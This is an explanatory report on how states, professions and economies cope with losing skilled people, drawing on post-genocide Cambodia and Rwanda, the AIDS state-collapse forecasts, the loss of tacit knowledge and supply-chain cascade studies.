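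*Justice Compromised* (2011), another Human Rights Watch report, describes accused people with little chance to defend themselves, judges who took bribes and neighbours who used false accusations to settle scores. Tens of thousands of the lay judges turned out to be suspects themselves. Gacaca also did not cover killings by the army that had won the war, so many Hutu families had no hearing for their dead. Phil Clark is more favourable in *The Gacaca Courts, Post-Genocide Justice and Reconciliation in Rwanda* (2010), arguing that the hearings let communities talk through what had happened, which conventional trials would not have done. Both accounts can be right. Gacaca's faults are easier to understand given that most prisoners would otherwise have had no trial, but its verdicts were still unreliable.

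### Why did some services return sooner?

| Function | First restart | Later milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Haiti: public finance | Payroll in about 1 year | All finance bodies normal after 7 years |
| Cambodia: schools | 8 months | Pupils of the period still had less education decades later |
| Cambodia: courts | Gradual, during the 1980s | School for judges after more than 20 years |
| Rwanda: genocide trials | About 2.5 years | Backlog cleared after 18 years, by lay courts |
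| Rwanda: qualified judges | Crash courses within a few years | Mostly law graduates after 10 years |

These dates measure different things, so we can't use them to rank the three countries exactly. But Cambodia and Rwanda lost far larger shares of their professionals than Haiti plausibly did, and both still built governments that have lasted for decades. The share of officials lost predicts the outcome here no better than the overall death toll did in earlier disasters.

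How quickly a profession recovered depended heavily on how low a standard people would accept. A barely trained teacher can teach a child to read, so Cambodian schools could open at once, but a barely trained surgeon is dangerous and a barely trained judge may be worse than none. Refilling a profession at its ordinary rate of intake would probably have taken decades, but Cambodia and Rwanda avoided this by changing who was allowed to do the job.

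Restaffing quickly with novices took a government with the power to change the rules. Vietnam's army backed Cambodia's government, and Rwanda's government had just won a war. Both could order thousands of novices into classrooms or courts, and neither had to worry much about losing an election. Haiti's president had to share decisions with donors, and his government already had little reach outside the capital. The control that sped up restaffing in Cambodia and Rwanda also left their courts under heavy political pressure, so the courts recovered their staff more convincingly than their ability to deliver justice.

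Outside help differed too. In Rwanda, much of it came from the hundreds of thousands of Tutsi refugees and their children who returned from Uganda, Burundi and elsewhere after 1994. Educated people among them filled many government posts. Cambodia had Vietnamese advisers, but most Western governments withheld development aid through the 1980s, and Cambodian professionals kept leaving. Haiti received far more money per person than Cambodia did, though little of it paid for permanent Haitian staff.

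Three countries are too few to separate these causes, and staff numbers can't separate them either. Haiti's government had 101,325 people on its payroll in early 2026, according to its budget figures. That is well above the 60,000 usually quoted for 2010, though the two counts may cover somewhat different staff. Yet in 2023, gangs reportedly controlled 80 per cent of Port-au-Prince.

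## Why did AIDS not cause the state collapses that were forecast?

AIDS also killed large numbers of officials and professionals, but over decades. It is the late stage of infection with HIV, a virus that spreads mainly through sex. Without treatment, HIV usually kills about ten years after infection, and most of those it kills are working-age adults. By 2001 about 22 million people had died, and in at least seven African countries more than a fifth of adults had the virus. Several analysts warned that governments could collapse. But states with very high infection rates, such as Botswana and South Africa, remained among the more stable in Africa.

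### What did the forecasters expect?

The most influential warning was the US National Intelligence Council's *The Global Infectious Disease Threat and Its Implications for the United States* (2000). It said that infectious disease was likely to worsen economic decay and political instability in the hardest-hit countries, and might cause them in some cases. It also said that AIDS and related diseases could kill up to a quarter of some populations in a decade or less. In the scenario the Council thought most likely, the threat would grow for ten years and then ease. In a more pessimistic scenario, HIV would spread through India, China and the former Soviet Union while drugs stayed too expensive for poor countries.

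The analysts had some reason for pessimism, because earlier forecasts had been too low. A 1996 model from the World Bank and the World Health Organization predicted that annual AIDS deaths would peak at 1.7 million in 2006, but 2.3 million people died of AIDS in 1998. The National Intelligence Council's *The Next Wave of HIV/AIDS* (2002) projected that infections in Nigeria, Ethiopia, Russia, India and China would rise from 14–23 million to 50–75 million by 2010, according to USINFO (2002), a US government news service.

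The International Crisis Group's *HIV/AIDS as a Security Issue* (2001) explained how AIDS deaths might weaken a government. Civil servants faced a higher risk of infection because they had steady pay, travelled for work and often lived away from their families. Their deaths would leave ministries, schools and clinics short of experienced staff just as demand for care rose and tax revenue fell. Citizens would then blame their leaders, and violence might follow, though the group did not claim that AIDS itself caused wars.

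Price-Smith and Daly (2004), in *Downward Spiral*, applied similar reasoning to Zimbabwe, where they put the infection rate at 34 per cent of adults. They reported a projection that AIDS would kill over 30 per cent of the population in ten years, and warned that the civil service could lose up to 40 per cent of its professionals. They argued that a weaker state would be less able to fight the epidemic, that the epidemic would then weaken the state further, and that the state might eventually fail. They expected similar effects in all societies with as much HIV. But they acknowledged that neighbouring Botswana, where HIV was slightly more common, was stable, which they credited to its mineral wealth and good leadership. They also found it hard to separate the economic damage caused by AIDS from that caused by President Robert Mugabe's government.

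Alex de Waal, a British researcher on famine and conflict in Africa, made the broadest argument. In *'AIDS related national crises' in Africa* (2002), he predicted that AIDS would cause crises that appeared as hunger or political turmoil, much as HIV kills through other infections. In *How will HIV/AIDS transform African governance?* (2003), he suggested that economic development and the growth of the bureaucratic state could reverse. When adults die younger, they save less and have less time to learn skills, and institutions get fewer years of work from each person they train.

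Shorter careers can badly damage an institution. In the earlier example of a profession with 1,000 members and 30 recruits a year, raising yearly departures from 3 to 6 per cent would eventually halve the membership. To stay at 1,000, the profession would need 60 recruits a year, and its members would have half as much experience on average.

### How many staff did AIDS kill?

Many of the figures for staff losses quoted at the time came from press reports or projections. The International Crisis Group, for example, cited a study projecting that between 25 and 50 per cent of Malawi's health workers might be dead by 2005. *High death rates in health care workers and teachers in Malawi* (Harries et al., 2002) counted deaths among staff in the country's hospitals and primary schools in 1999, and found that about 2 per cent of each group had died that year. At that rate, about a tenth of the staff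 would die in five years. Unless death rates rose steeply after 1999, the losses were far smaller than projected, though still severe for a poor country.

In Zambia, the education ministry recorded about 1,300 teacher deaths from all causes in the first ten months of 1998. UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on AIDS, said this was equivalent to two-thirds of the new teachers the country trained each year. The count fits fairly well with the International Crisis Group's figure of five teacher deaths a day, which came from a news agency. The group also quoted a report that Zambia's state electricity company had lost over 9 per cent of its workforce to AIDS in ten years, and that staff deaths had caused power cuts. That is less than 1 per cent a year, so it is plausible that the deaths caused power cuts only if the company lost people it could not easily replace.

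Some of the infection rates quoted were hard to believe. One newspaper reported that seven in ten teachers in Swaziland had HIV, but UNAIDS later put the rate for all Swazi adults at 26 per cent. Reliable counts of deaths were also scarce. In an inaugural lecture at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (2008), the demographer Ian Timaeus pointed out that most African countries had not asked about adult deaths in their censuses around 2000. International agencies published estimates for every country anyway, and researchers and journalists repeated them.

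The projection for Zimbabwe doesn't fit the estimates available at the time. The country had about 12 million people, so losing 30 per cent in ten years would mean 3.6 million deaths, or 360,000 a year. UNAIDS estimated 200,000 AIDS deaths there in 2001, and about two million infected adults. To reach 3.6 million, all of those adults and another 1.6 million people would have had to die within the decade, but most adults infected during that time would still have been alive at the end of it.

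### What did later research find?

The AIDS, Security and Conflict Initiative, with de Waal as research director, commissioned 29 studies between 2006 and 2008 to test these fears. *HIV/AIDS, Security and Conflict* (de Waal, Klot and colleagues, 2009) concluded that AIDS had not brought down states or armies, but had damaged local government and services in ways that national indicators did not show.

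Two of the studies compared countries' HIV rates with standard measures of state fragility and found no sign that countries with more HIV were more fragile. Swaziland, Botswana, Lesotho, South Africa and Namibia had some of the highest infection rates in the world, but none was among the twenty most fragile states on either of two general indexes. Somalia, which ranked most fragile on both, had an infection rate of 0.5 per cent. However, an earlier study by another researcher had found worse governance where HIV was more common.

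These comparisons rule out a general collapse, but they can't show that AIDS did little harm. Botswana and South Africa were richer and better governed than Somalia before the epidemic, and might have done better still without it.

The fear about armies rested partly on a claim that soldiers were two to five times as likely as civilians to have HIV. *Governing a World with HIV and Aids*, an essay by de Waal in The Cairo Review, reports that at least ten publications repeated it. But infantry armies mostly recruited young rural men, whose infection rates were low but rose with length of service. Armies also keep spare staff, especially in the lower ranks, because they expect to lose people. Pilots, technicians and senior officers were harder to replace. Many armies tested recruits and rejected those with HIV, which protected the army but left civilian society to deal with the problem.

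Damage was easier to find in local government. Chirambo and Steyn studied twelve South African municipalities for the initiative and found consistently raised death rates among councillors aged 29 to 42. Lower-paid councillors took more sick leave and got less done. Only one of the 3,895 councillors in the sample was open about having HIV, and most of those surveyed thought disclosure would ruin a political career. Some withdrew from public duties without explanation, which left some communities poorly represented. Chirambo and Steyn considered AIDS one of several causes of poor services and did not find an acute crisis.

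National measures of state strength could easily miss the damage AIDS did to local councils and hospitals. The World Bank's index, for instance, scores countries on sixteen criteria such as debt policy, trade and the quality of budgeting, but doesn't count vacant council seats or the patients hospitals send home. UNAIDS estimated that families provided up to 90 per cent of care for the sick at home, mostly through the unpaid work of women and girls. De Waal and colleagues complain that "resilience" was becoming a polite word for the absence of state care.

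Swaziland came closest to the forecasts. Its daily death rate passed the level at which aid agencies normally declare an emergency, and living standards fell, but the state survived. Swaziland is very small, and the economist Tony Barnett, cited in The Cairo Review, warned against treating it as a model for larger countries.

De Waal was partly judging his own predictions, and he had changed his mind before the initiative finished. He argued in *AIDS and power* (2008) that social and political life in Africa remained remarkably normal and that democracy was spreading. He has since called his early work unduly pessimistic. In 2008, the National Intelligence Council also dropped its predictions of African state collapse. The claim that national governments survived doesn't depend on de Waal's judgement, though the evidence on local damage comes from far fewer studies.

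### Why did governments keep working?

The deaths were spread over years, so institutions had time to replace people. In the profession whose yearly departures double, membership would take about twelve years to fall from 1,000 to 750. An employer could see the shortage coming and train more recruits. But long illnesses cause problems that sudden deaths do not, because a sick official may occupy a post for years while doing little work. In Swaziland, some healthy senior officials retired early because they feared that payments to sick colleagues would drain the pension fund.

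Many of the workers who died could also be replaced. Populations in eastern and southern Africa were young and still growing, and many people had no job, so posts that needed little training were fairly easy to fill. Experienced doctors could not be replaced this way, and many doctors and nurses were emigrating. Richer countries could hire skilled foreigners. Russia had fewer young people to draw on because its birth rate had fallen.

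Families absorbed much of the damage that analysts had expected to reach the state. Relatives took in orphans, so the average household grew and very few children had to run a home alone. Voters tended to see AIDS as a personal misfortune rather than a government failure, and they rarely named it as a priority in opinion surveys. People mostly didn't turn against their rulers over worse services, though forecasters had assumed they would.

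Foreign money arrived later. The United States launched its main AIDS programme, PEPFAR, in 2003, and The Cairo Review argues that it would not have existed in that form without the fear that states would collapse. The forecasts may therefore have helped to prevent the collapses they predicted. Aid didn't always reach the places that needed it, though. In the Indonesian region of Papua, corruption and competing demands caused local spending on HIV to fall even as the central government sent more money for it.

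Antiretroviral drugs, which stop HIV from multiplying, probably did the most to change the course of the epidemic. In 2000 a year's treatment cost more than $10,000, but competition from generic manufacturers cut the price to a few hundred dollars within a few years. The number of people taking the drugs in sub-Saharan Africa rose from about 100,000 at the end of 2003 to nearly three million at the end of 2008. AIDS deaths there began to fall in the middle of the decade.

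The timing helps to separate these explanations. At the end of 2003, AIDS was killing well over a million people a year in sub-Saharan Africa, and hardly any patients there had treatment. Governments had kept working until then mainly without the drugs or large foreign programmes, so the slow pace of deaths, the supply of young workers and the efforts of families probably explain most of their early survival. The drugs and foreign money better explain why the pressure on governments then eased. No study has measured how much each factor contributed.

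### Would the same protections work in a sudden worldwide disaster?

A disaster that killed as many people as AIDS did, but in a few months, would take away the time to train replacements, which was the most important protection. If the deaths fell evenly across ages, there would still be young people to recruit, but many posts would have to be filled at once.

A worldwide disaster could also cut off outside help, whether from foreign donors or from other parts of the same country. Donors could pay for African clinics because AIDS had left their own economies largely unharmed. The initiative's study of Manipur and Nagaland, two small Indian states with high HIV rates, found only modest effects on government and noted that the rest of India could absorb such shocks.

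New drugs would probably come too late. Researchers identified HIV in 1983, but effective combination treatment became available in rich countries only in about 1996, and most African patients waited roughly another decade for it. Families could respond at once, but only if enough adults were healthy, and in Western Samoa in 1918 too few were.

### How wrong were the forecasters?

Some of the forecasts greatly overestimated the number of infections. The National Intelligence Council expected at least 50 million in five countries by 2010, but UNAIDS estimated a worldwide total of about 33 million in 2007. In Asia and eastern Europe, HIV had spread among drug users and sex workers but not through the general population as it had in southern Africa. New infections worldwide were already near their peak when the Council predicted a rapid rise.

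De Waal thinks the forecasts were wrong because forecasters, himself included, extended existing trends without asking how people would respond, and went from saying that something might happen to saying that it would. Many listed ways in which deaths could weaken a state but rarely looked for anything that might have the opposite effect. *Downward Spiral*, for example, should have treated Botswana's stability as a reason to doubt that high infection rates would have similar effects everywhere.

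The Council's 2000 estimate was more careful than its reputation suggests. The Council said only that disease might provoke instability in some cases, especially in the darker scenario, and the scenario it thought most likely was roughly right about AIDS. Such hedged claims are also hard to disprove. The darker scenario assumed that poor countries would never be able to afford the drugs. That assumption was wrong, so events did not show what would have happened if it had been right.

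The survival of African states is weak evidence about what happens when a quarter of a population dies within ten years, because losses on that scale were forecast but did not occur. Zimbabwe's population grew from 11.6 million in the 2002 census to 13.1 million in the 2012 census, despite heavy emigration and one of the worst AIDS epidemics in the world.

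## Can knowledge die with the people who hold it?

A sudden disaster, unlike AIDS, can kill everyone who knows how to do a job before they teach anybody else. The survivors must then relearn the skill from books, old equipment or outsiders, or do without it. Their chances of relearning it depend partly on how much of it people had written down.

### Why can't people just follow the instructions?

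The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the idea of tacit, or unwritten, knowledge famous in the 1960s, observed that we know more than we can tell. A cyclist can balance without being able to explain how, and reading an explanation wouldn't teach anyone to ride. Other knowledge could be written down, but people may think it too obvious to record, want to keep it from rivals, or not realise that it matters.

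Even experts can struggle to copy a device from a written description. For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed physicists in British laboratories who were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. The design was in print, but Collins found that everyone who succeeded had been in contact with someone who already had a working laser. Some people failed even with that help.

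Boyd, Richerson and Henrich make a similar argument about survival in the Arctic in *The cultural niche* (2011). Sir John Franklin's British expedition became trapped in the ice at King William Island in 1846 with an extensive library and a three-year supply of food, and everyone died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for centuries. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to hunt seals and make skin clothing, and survived with his crew. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Franklin had far more men to feed and they may have had lead poisoning. But it does suggest that intelligence and books are a poor substitute for learning from people who already have the skills.

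### Did an epidemic cost the Polar Inuit their kayaks?

The best-known story of a skill dying with its holders comes from the Polar Inuit, or Inughuit, of north-west Greenland. Boyd and his co-authors write that an epidemic in the 1820s killed the older, more knowledgeable people, and custom required survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The community lost its kayaks, bows and arrows, and three-pronged fishing spears called leisters. Two explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 reported that the tools were missing. Without them, the Polar Inuit could not hunt caribou, could hunt seals for only part of the year, and caught few of the char that filled their streams.

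They remembered that such tools had existed but did not know how to make them. A bow, for example, was hard to make from memory. Arctic driftwood makes poor bows, so Inuit bowyers farther west curved the wood backwards and lashed a web of sinew to it for strength. They probably used lashing because no glue would hold in the damp cold. A hunter who had only seen such a bow as a child would have had to rediscover all this by trial and error, with no bow to copy if the old ones were in graves.

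Migrants brought the skills back. More than forty people from Baffin Island, in what is now Canada, set out north under a shaman named Qitlaq. Most turned back, but a small group reached Greenland in the early 1860s and reintroduced the kayak and the bow, according to *Merqusâq (Ca. 1850-1916)*, Mary-Rousselière's (1983) short biography of one of the migrants. Boyd and his co-authors add that the kayaks the Polar Inuit used around 1900 looked like the broad ones of Baffin Island rather than the slim ones of west Greenland. This is good evidence that the Polar Inuit learned the design from the migrants rather than reinventing it.

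The epidemic is much less certain than the return of the kayak. The source for it is *The people of the Polar north* (1908), an English compilation of two Danish books by the explorer Knud Rasmussen, who first visited in 1903. One of his informants, Merqusâq, was born around 1850 and reached Greenland as an adolescent. Merqusâq saw the kayak return but could have heard about an epidemic in the 1820s only from others. The story was therefore retold at least once and translated before it reached English readers, about eighty years after the events it describes.

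The date is also doubtful. John Ross, who made the first recorded European contact with the Polar Inuit in 1818, reported that they had no boats. An epidemic in the 1820s can't explain a loss that had already happened. Walls, Knudsen and Larsen (2015), in *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century*, radiocarbon-dated antler from a kayak found in the region in 1921. The antler was surprisingly recent, and they argue that local people went on using kayaks until shortly before the colonial period. Their work narrows the period when the skill could have disappeared, but it doesn't identify the cause.

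An earlier epidemic could have killed the kayak makers, and some archaeologists still think disease is the most likely explanation. Colder summers are another possibility, since kayaks are little use where the sea stays frozen. But Boyd and his co-authors point out that the population shrank while the tools were missing, adopted them at once when they returned, and then grew. The growth is weaker evidence because the migrants' children contributed to it. The ethnologist Rolf Gilberg estimated that about 38 per cent of the Polar Inuit had some migrant ancestry a century later.

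The case is useful even without the epidemic. For at least four decades, a small, isolated community lacked tools it could have used, and it regained them only when people who knew how to make them arrived.

### Does a smaller population forget more?

Joseph Henrich, one of Boyd's co-authors, had already proposed a more general reason why small groups might lose skills. In the model that Henrich (2004) set out in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, each generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the one before. Most learners end up worse than their teacher, but a few do better through luck or talent. A large group is more likely to include one of these exceptional learners, who then becomes the teacher of the next generation. The average level of skill, z, changes in each generation by

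Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

N is the number of people who learn from one another, α measures how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher, and β measures how much learners vary. Skill holds steady when N equals e^(α/β − 0.577) and declines in smaller groups.

If a skill is so hard that α is seven times β, a group needs about 616 people to maintain it. A group of 1,000 would be improving at the skill, but if an epidemic killed half of them, the 500 survivors would start to lose it. An easier skill, with α only five times β, requires about 83 people, so the same 500 survivors could maintain it.

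In this model, skill declines slowly. The 500 survivors would lose only about 0.2β per generation, which is small compared with the ordinary differences between learners. In the Polar Inuit story, by contrast, every expert dies at once. A country that lost half its people would have far more urgent problems than this slow decline, unless it stayed small and isolated for centuries.

Tasmania, Henrich's main example, stayed isolated for thousands of years after rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich argued that over roughly 8,000 years its people lost valuable skills, probably including how to make bone tools, fitted cold-weather clothing, fishing spears and boomerangs, because too few people were left to learn from one another.

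*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) rejects both the example and the model. According to the paper, bone points are the only kind of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. People made them by breaking long bones and rubbing the ends on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making seaworthy bark canoes, woven baskets and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make, so a shortage of skilled learners is an odd explanation for giving up bone points.

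Vaesen and his co-authors object to the model because people in small societies seem to learn mostly from their parents, not from the best practitioner. When they simulated learning from parents alone, population size made no difference. They add that learners can make up for the loss of a gifted teacher by practising more. A village whose catch falls from 100 fish a day to 90 after an epidemic may still have enough, since it has fewer people to feed. Of the eight studies they counted that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology, only two found that population size mattered.

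Henrich, Boyd and seven others replied the same year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They point out that the 2004 paper had already allowed for learning from parents. If learners copy the best person only a fraction p of the time, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by p, so skills change more slowly but the critical group size stays the same. The effect vanishes only if nobody ever copies a more successful person. They cite evidence that people do copy the more successful, as when young Aka foragers in central Africa learn from great hunters, and laboratory experiments in which larger groups kept complicated skills better. They also object that the negative studies used census populations, when the effect depends on how many people share information.

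The reply is persuasive about the model, but it makes the theory harder to test, because it is hard to measure who shared information with whom in a past society. The reply also leaves Tasmania for a separate paper and says that little depends on it, so the objection about bone points remains unanswered. Isolation can probably erode difficult skills, but Tasmania is weak evidence that it has.

### What happens when scientists and inventors disappear?

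Modern cases provide better data than prehistoric ones, though the losses were smaller. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), the economist Fabian Waldinger compared the loss of people with the loss of buildings in German and Austrian university departments of physics, chemistry and mathematics. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed about 15 per cent of the scientists in these departments because they were Jewish or politically unwelcome. Some departments lost many people and others none. Allied bombing later destroyed the buildings of some departments but not others.

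Losing a tenth of its scientists reduced a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how much departments normally differ, compared with about 0.05 for losing a tenth of its buildings. The bombed departments had caught up by the 1960s, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980. Waldinger found that departments that lost distinguished scientists later hired weaker ones, which helps explain why the damage lasted nearly fifty years.

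That result is about departments competing for staff, and rivals may have gained what a department lost. Most of the dismissed scientists also survived, and many took their knowledge abroad. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger found in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014) that patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields. If the scientists had died instead, German departments would have suffered about as much and the United States would have gained nothing.

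Two of Waldinger's other studies suggest that the knowledge passed from professors to students more than between colleagues. *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) found no sign that professors who stayed became less productive when colleagues in their department were dismissed. But *Quality Matters* (2010) found that doctoral students whose departments lost good professors did worse and were less likely to become professors themselves. The students were still learning skills that established scientists already had.

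Deaths of individual scientists measurably reduce their collaborators' output. *Superstar Extinction* (Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, 2010) examines the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. It fell more among those who worked on similar ideas, but not clearly more among those who worked nearby, so losing the scientist's ideas seems to have mattered more than losing daily contact.

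The wider field can benefit, however. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined 452 such deaths. Collaborators published much less in the dead scientist's field, but outsiders published about 8 per cent more, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. The outsiders had often been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. A field can replace a star when plenty of trained people outside it are ready to enter, and mass death would reduce their number.

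Teams also build up knowledge of how to work together. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell (2018) linked American patents to tax records and identified 4,714 inventors who died before 60. They compared these inventors' collaborators with those of similar inventors who lived. Eight years after the death, the collaborators of the dead inventors earned 4 per cent less than the comparison group and had 15 per cent fewer patents, weighted by citations. The effect was largest in close teams that had worked together for a long time.

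Mass death would break up many such teams. If half of all inventors died at random, half of the survivors who had worked in pairs would have lost their partner. In teams of four, only one survivor in eight would still have all three colleagues. Yet the inventors who saw a 15 per cent drop still knew how to invent and could find new partners. After mass death, good partners might be harder to find because many other survivors would be looking too.

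### Can a country forget how to make a nuclear weapon?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi questioned the common assumption that the atomic bomb cannot be uninvented. They argued that if design work ceased and the last designers died without successors, anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of it. The weapons designers they interviewed relied on approximate computer models, and learned when to trust them through years of work alongside experienced colleagues. Nuclear tests had also shown designers when their judgement was wrong, but the United States stopped testing in 1992.

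They cited the Soviet and British bomb programs as evidence. Soviet scientists had detailed information about the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and British scientists had worked on the original project, yet both countries still needed years to build their own. Much of that time went to producing plutonium, so a lack of tacit knowledge doesn't explain the whole delay.

An American experiment suggests otherwise. In the mid-1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. After about three years they had a design that the laboratory judged credible. But they never had to build it, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. MacKenzie and Spinardi claimed only that the skill of making a reliable weapon might be lost, while the basic physics would survive in libraries.

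The United States did lose part of that skill. Until 1989, a plant in Tennessee made a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for some American warheads. When the government needed more in the 2000s to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines, it had trouble producing the material. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the nuclear agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The problem cost $69 million and delayed the refurbishment programme by at least a year.

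Records and retired staff would not have been enough to remake Fogbank. *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), an article in Los Alamos National Laboratory's weapons journal, explains that the new material kept failing even when the engineers thought they had restored the old process. They eventually found that the material needed an impurity in one of the original ingredients to work properly. The original workers had never known that the impurity mattered, and modern suppliers' cleaner methods removed it.

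Retirement and about a decade without production caused this loss of knowledge. Deaths in a disaster could have much the same effect within weeks. The American engineers had money, laboratories, old samples to analyse and some former workers to consult. Survivors of a catastrophe might have none of these. But the engineers did succeed, and they had to meet an unusually exacting standard. A society in trouble could often accept a cruder substitute, as Cambodia did with its teachers.

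### Which knowledge is most at risk?

Whether a skill survives mass death depends more on how many people hold it than on the size of the population. If half of all people die at random, a skill that only three people have has a one in eight chance of disappearing. If twenty people have it, the chance is about one in a million. The risk is higher when the experts work together, so the skill most likely to vanish is one that a single team practises at a single site. Ordinary farming, carpentry or nursing would be almost impossible to wipe out in a large country.

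Skills that people rarely use can be lost even without a disaster. Fogbank production stopped for so long that its workers dispersed, and nobody noticed the loss until the government needed the material again. Newcomers keep learning the skills that daily work requires. The Black Death killed Perpignan's most experienced scribes, but younger men who wrote the same documents every week carried on the work.

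A skill that takes ten years to learn is also harder to restore than one that takes ten weeks. A few surviving experts might be enough to save it, but they would have to choose between teaching and doing the work. When professors in Germany left, their doctoral students suffered, while established scientists could manage. A profession may therefore look healthy for years after losing its teachers. Reliance on AI could create a similar hidden weakness if people stop practising skills they would need without it.

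Some knowledge also can't be used without special equipment. The Polar Inuit needed no factory to make kayaks again once someone had shown them how, but a surviving Fogbank worker could not have made the material without the plant and the right ingredients. Equipment can also preserve knowledge. If a working machine survives, people may be able to take it apart and copy it, provided they have the tools to make its parts.

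The fear that survivors won't regain lost skills in time is therefore most justified for work that is done rarely and by few people, and that requires long training and special equipment. Such skills may be a small part of what a society knows, but losing one could matter a great deal if a hospital, power station or waterworks depends on it.

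## Do supply chains fail in cascades when workers are lost?

A waterworks can stop even if all its staff survive, because it also needs electricity, chlorine and spare parts from firms that may have lost their workers. When a firm stops producing, its customers run short of what it made, and its suppliers lose its orders. Those firms may then cut back too and pass the damage on. The damage may grow as it spreads, until one failed sector brings down the rest, or it may fade.

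Whether a shortage spreads depends largely on what customers can do about the missing input. A waterworks that gets no chlorine may find another supplier, use its stored chlorine, or pump untreated water and tell people to boil it. Finding another supplier is probably easiest after a fire at one chlorine factory, but after mass death the other suppliers will be short of staff too, so customers will more often have to use their stocks or do without.

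### How can two networks bring each other down?

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) proposed an influential mathematical model of cascades. The model can represent a power grid and the computer network that controls it. Each power station is paired with one computer. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main surviving part of its own network.

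Suppose a disaster knocks out some of the power stations. The computers they supplied shut down, which cuts other computers off from the main network. The stations that relied on those computers then stop, which isolates more stations. This continues until the failures stop spreading or nothing is left.

If a share p of the stations survives the first blow, the share P still working at the end is the largest solution of

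P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²,

where k is the average number of links each station or computer has within its own network. For a grid that depends on no other network, the bracket is not squared.

If stations have four links each and 62 per cent survive the first blow, 37 per cent are still working when the cascade ends. If 61 per cent survive, every station fails. A grid that did not depend on computers would still have 54 per cent of its stations working after the same blow. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research, also reports that single networks decline gradually as damage increases, while linked networks can collapse abruptly.

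The model gives some support to the idea that societies collapse once losses pass a threshold, but it assumes that each station has only one computer with no backup and that nobody repairs anything. In a real blackout, engineers can start generators, operate some equipment by hand and reconnect the grid one section at a time. Whether a real cascade continues depends partly on whether crews can repair things faster than they fail. Mass death would slow the repairs, but the model can't be used to estimate by how much because it doesn't include repair crews. Its 61 per cent threshold therefore doesn't apply to any actual country.

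### How far did the damage spread after Japan's 2011 earthquake?

Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, traced losses between firms after the earthquake and tsunami that struck north-east Japan in March 2011. They used a credit agency's records of who bought from whom, which covered about half of Japan's firms and nearly all of those with more than five employees. They used addresses to identify the firms in the disaster area, then compared sales at those firms' trading partners with sales at firms further away in the supply chain.

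Sales growth in the following year fell by 3.8 percentage points among customers of the stricken firms and by 3.1 points among their suppliers. It fell by 2.8 points among the customers' customers and by 2.1 points among the suppliers' suppliers. The damage spread to even more distant firms but weakened at each step.

Even so, links between firms added to the national loss. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6 per cent of Japan's output, but Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster lowered national growth by 0.47 percentage points. They estimate that the loss would have been 0.21 points, less than half as large, if firms inside the area had not traded with firms outside it. These national figures come from a model and are less certain than the effects on sales. Other economists have put more emphasis on the long drop in energy output after the disaster, which included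 the failure of the Fukushima nuclear plant.

The disaster left about 22,000 people dead or missing, less than 0.02 per cent of Japan's population. It is good evidence of how lost production spreads through an otherwise intact economy, but weaker evidence of the effects of mass death, because most Japanese firms that lost a supplier could look for another whose staff were alive and at work.

Carvalho and colleagues also cite Barrot and Sauvagnat's study of natural disasters in the United States. When a disaster hit a supplier, its customers lost a lot of output. The customers' other suppliers suffered too, but only if the affected supplier made specialised inputs that were hard to replace.

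### Can one firm disrupt a quarter of an economy?

Losing a few particular firms may do far more damage than the average in Japan suggests. Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, used tax records to map the trade between 91,595 Hungarian firms in 2017. They then simulated closing each firm to calculate how much of the country's output this could affect if nobody replaced the firm's products or its orders.

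The failure of a single firm would reduce total output by less than 1 per cent for 99.8 per cent of firms, but by about 23 per cent for each of 32 firms. These 32 were in industries such as energy, chemicals, electronics and machine repair, and some were small. About two-thirds of the 32 depended on one another so closely that the failure of any one would stop the others, and most of the rest supplied that group.

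The result depends heavily on which inputs a firm can do without. Diem and colleagues assumed that a manufacturer needs all its physical inputs but can manage for a while without most services. When they made every input essential for every firm, 66 firms could each affect about 42 per cent of output. When they made none essential, the group of very risky firms disappeared. The tax records show what firms buy but not what they need, so the 23 per cent is better read as a measure of the economy's exposure than as a forecast.

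In ordinary times, it is unlikely that any of 32 particular firms will suddenly close. Mass death would threaten all of them at once. If each had a 5 per cent chance of stopping, independently of the others, the chance that at least one stopped would be 81 per cent.

Two firms that fail together can also do more damage than the sum of what each would do by failing alone. *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner, 2026) measured this effect by applying a similar model to about 100,000 firms in Ecuador. In a supply network centred on the country's shellfish industry, closing one large cargo-handling firm cut output by 6.5 per cent and closing a smaller one cut it by 0.2 per cent. Closing both cut it by 35 per cent, because customers could no longer switch from one to the other.

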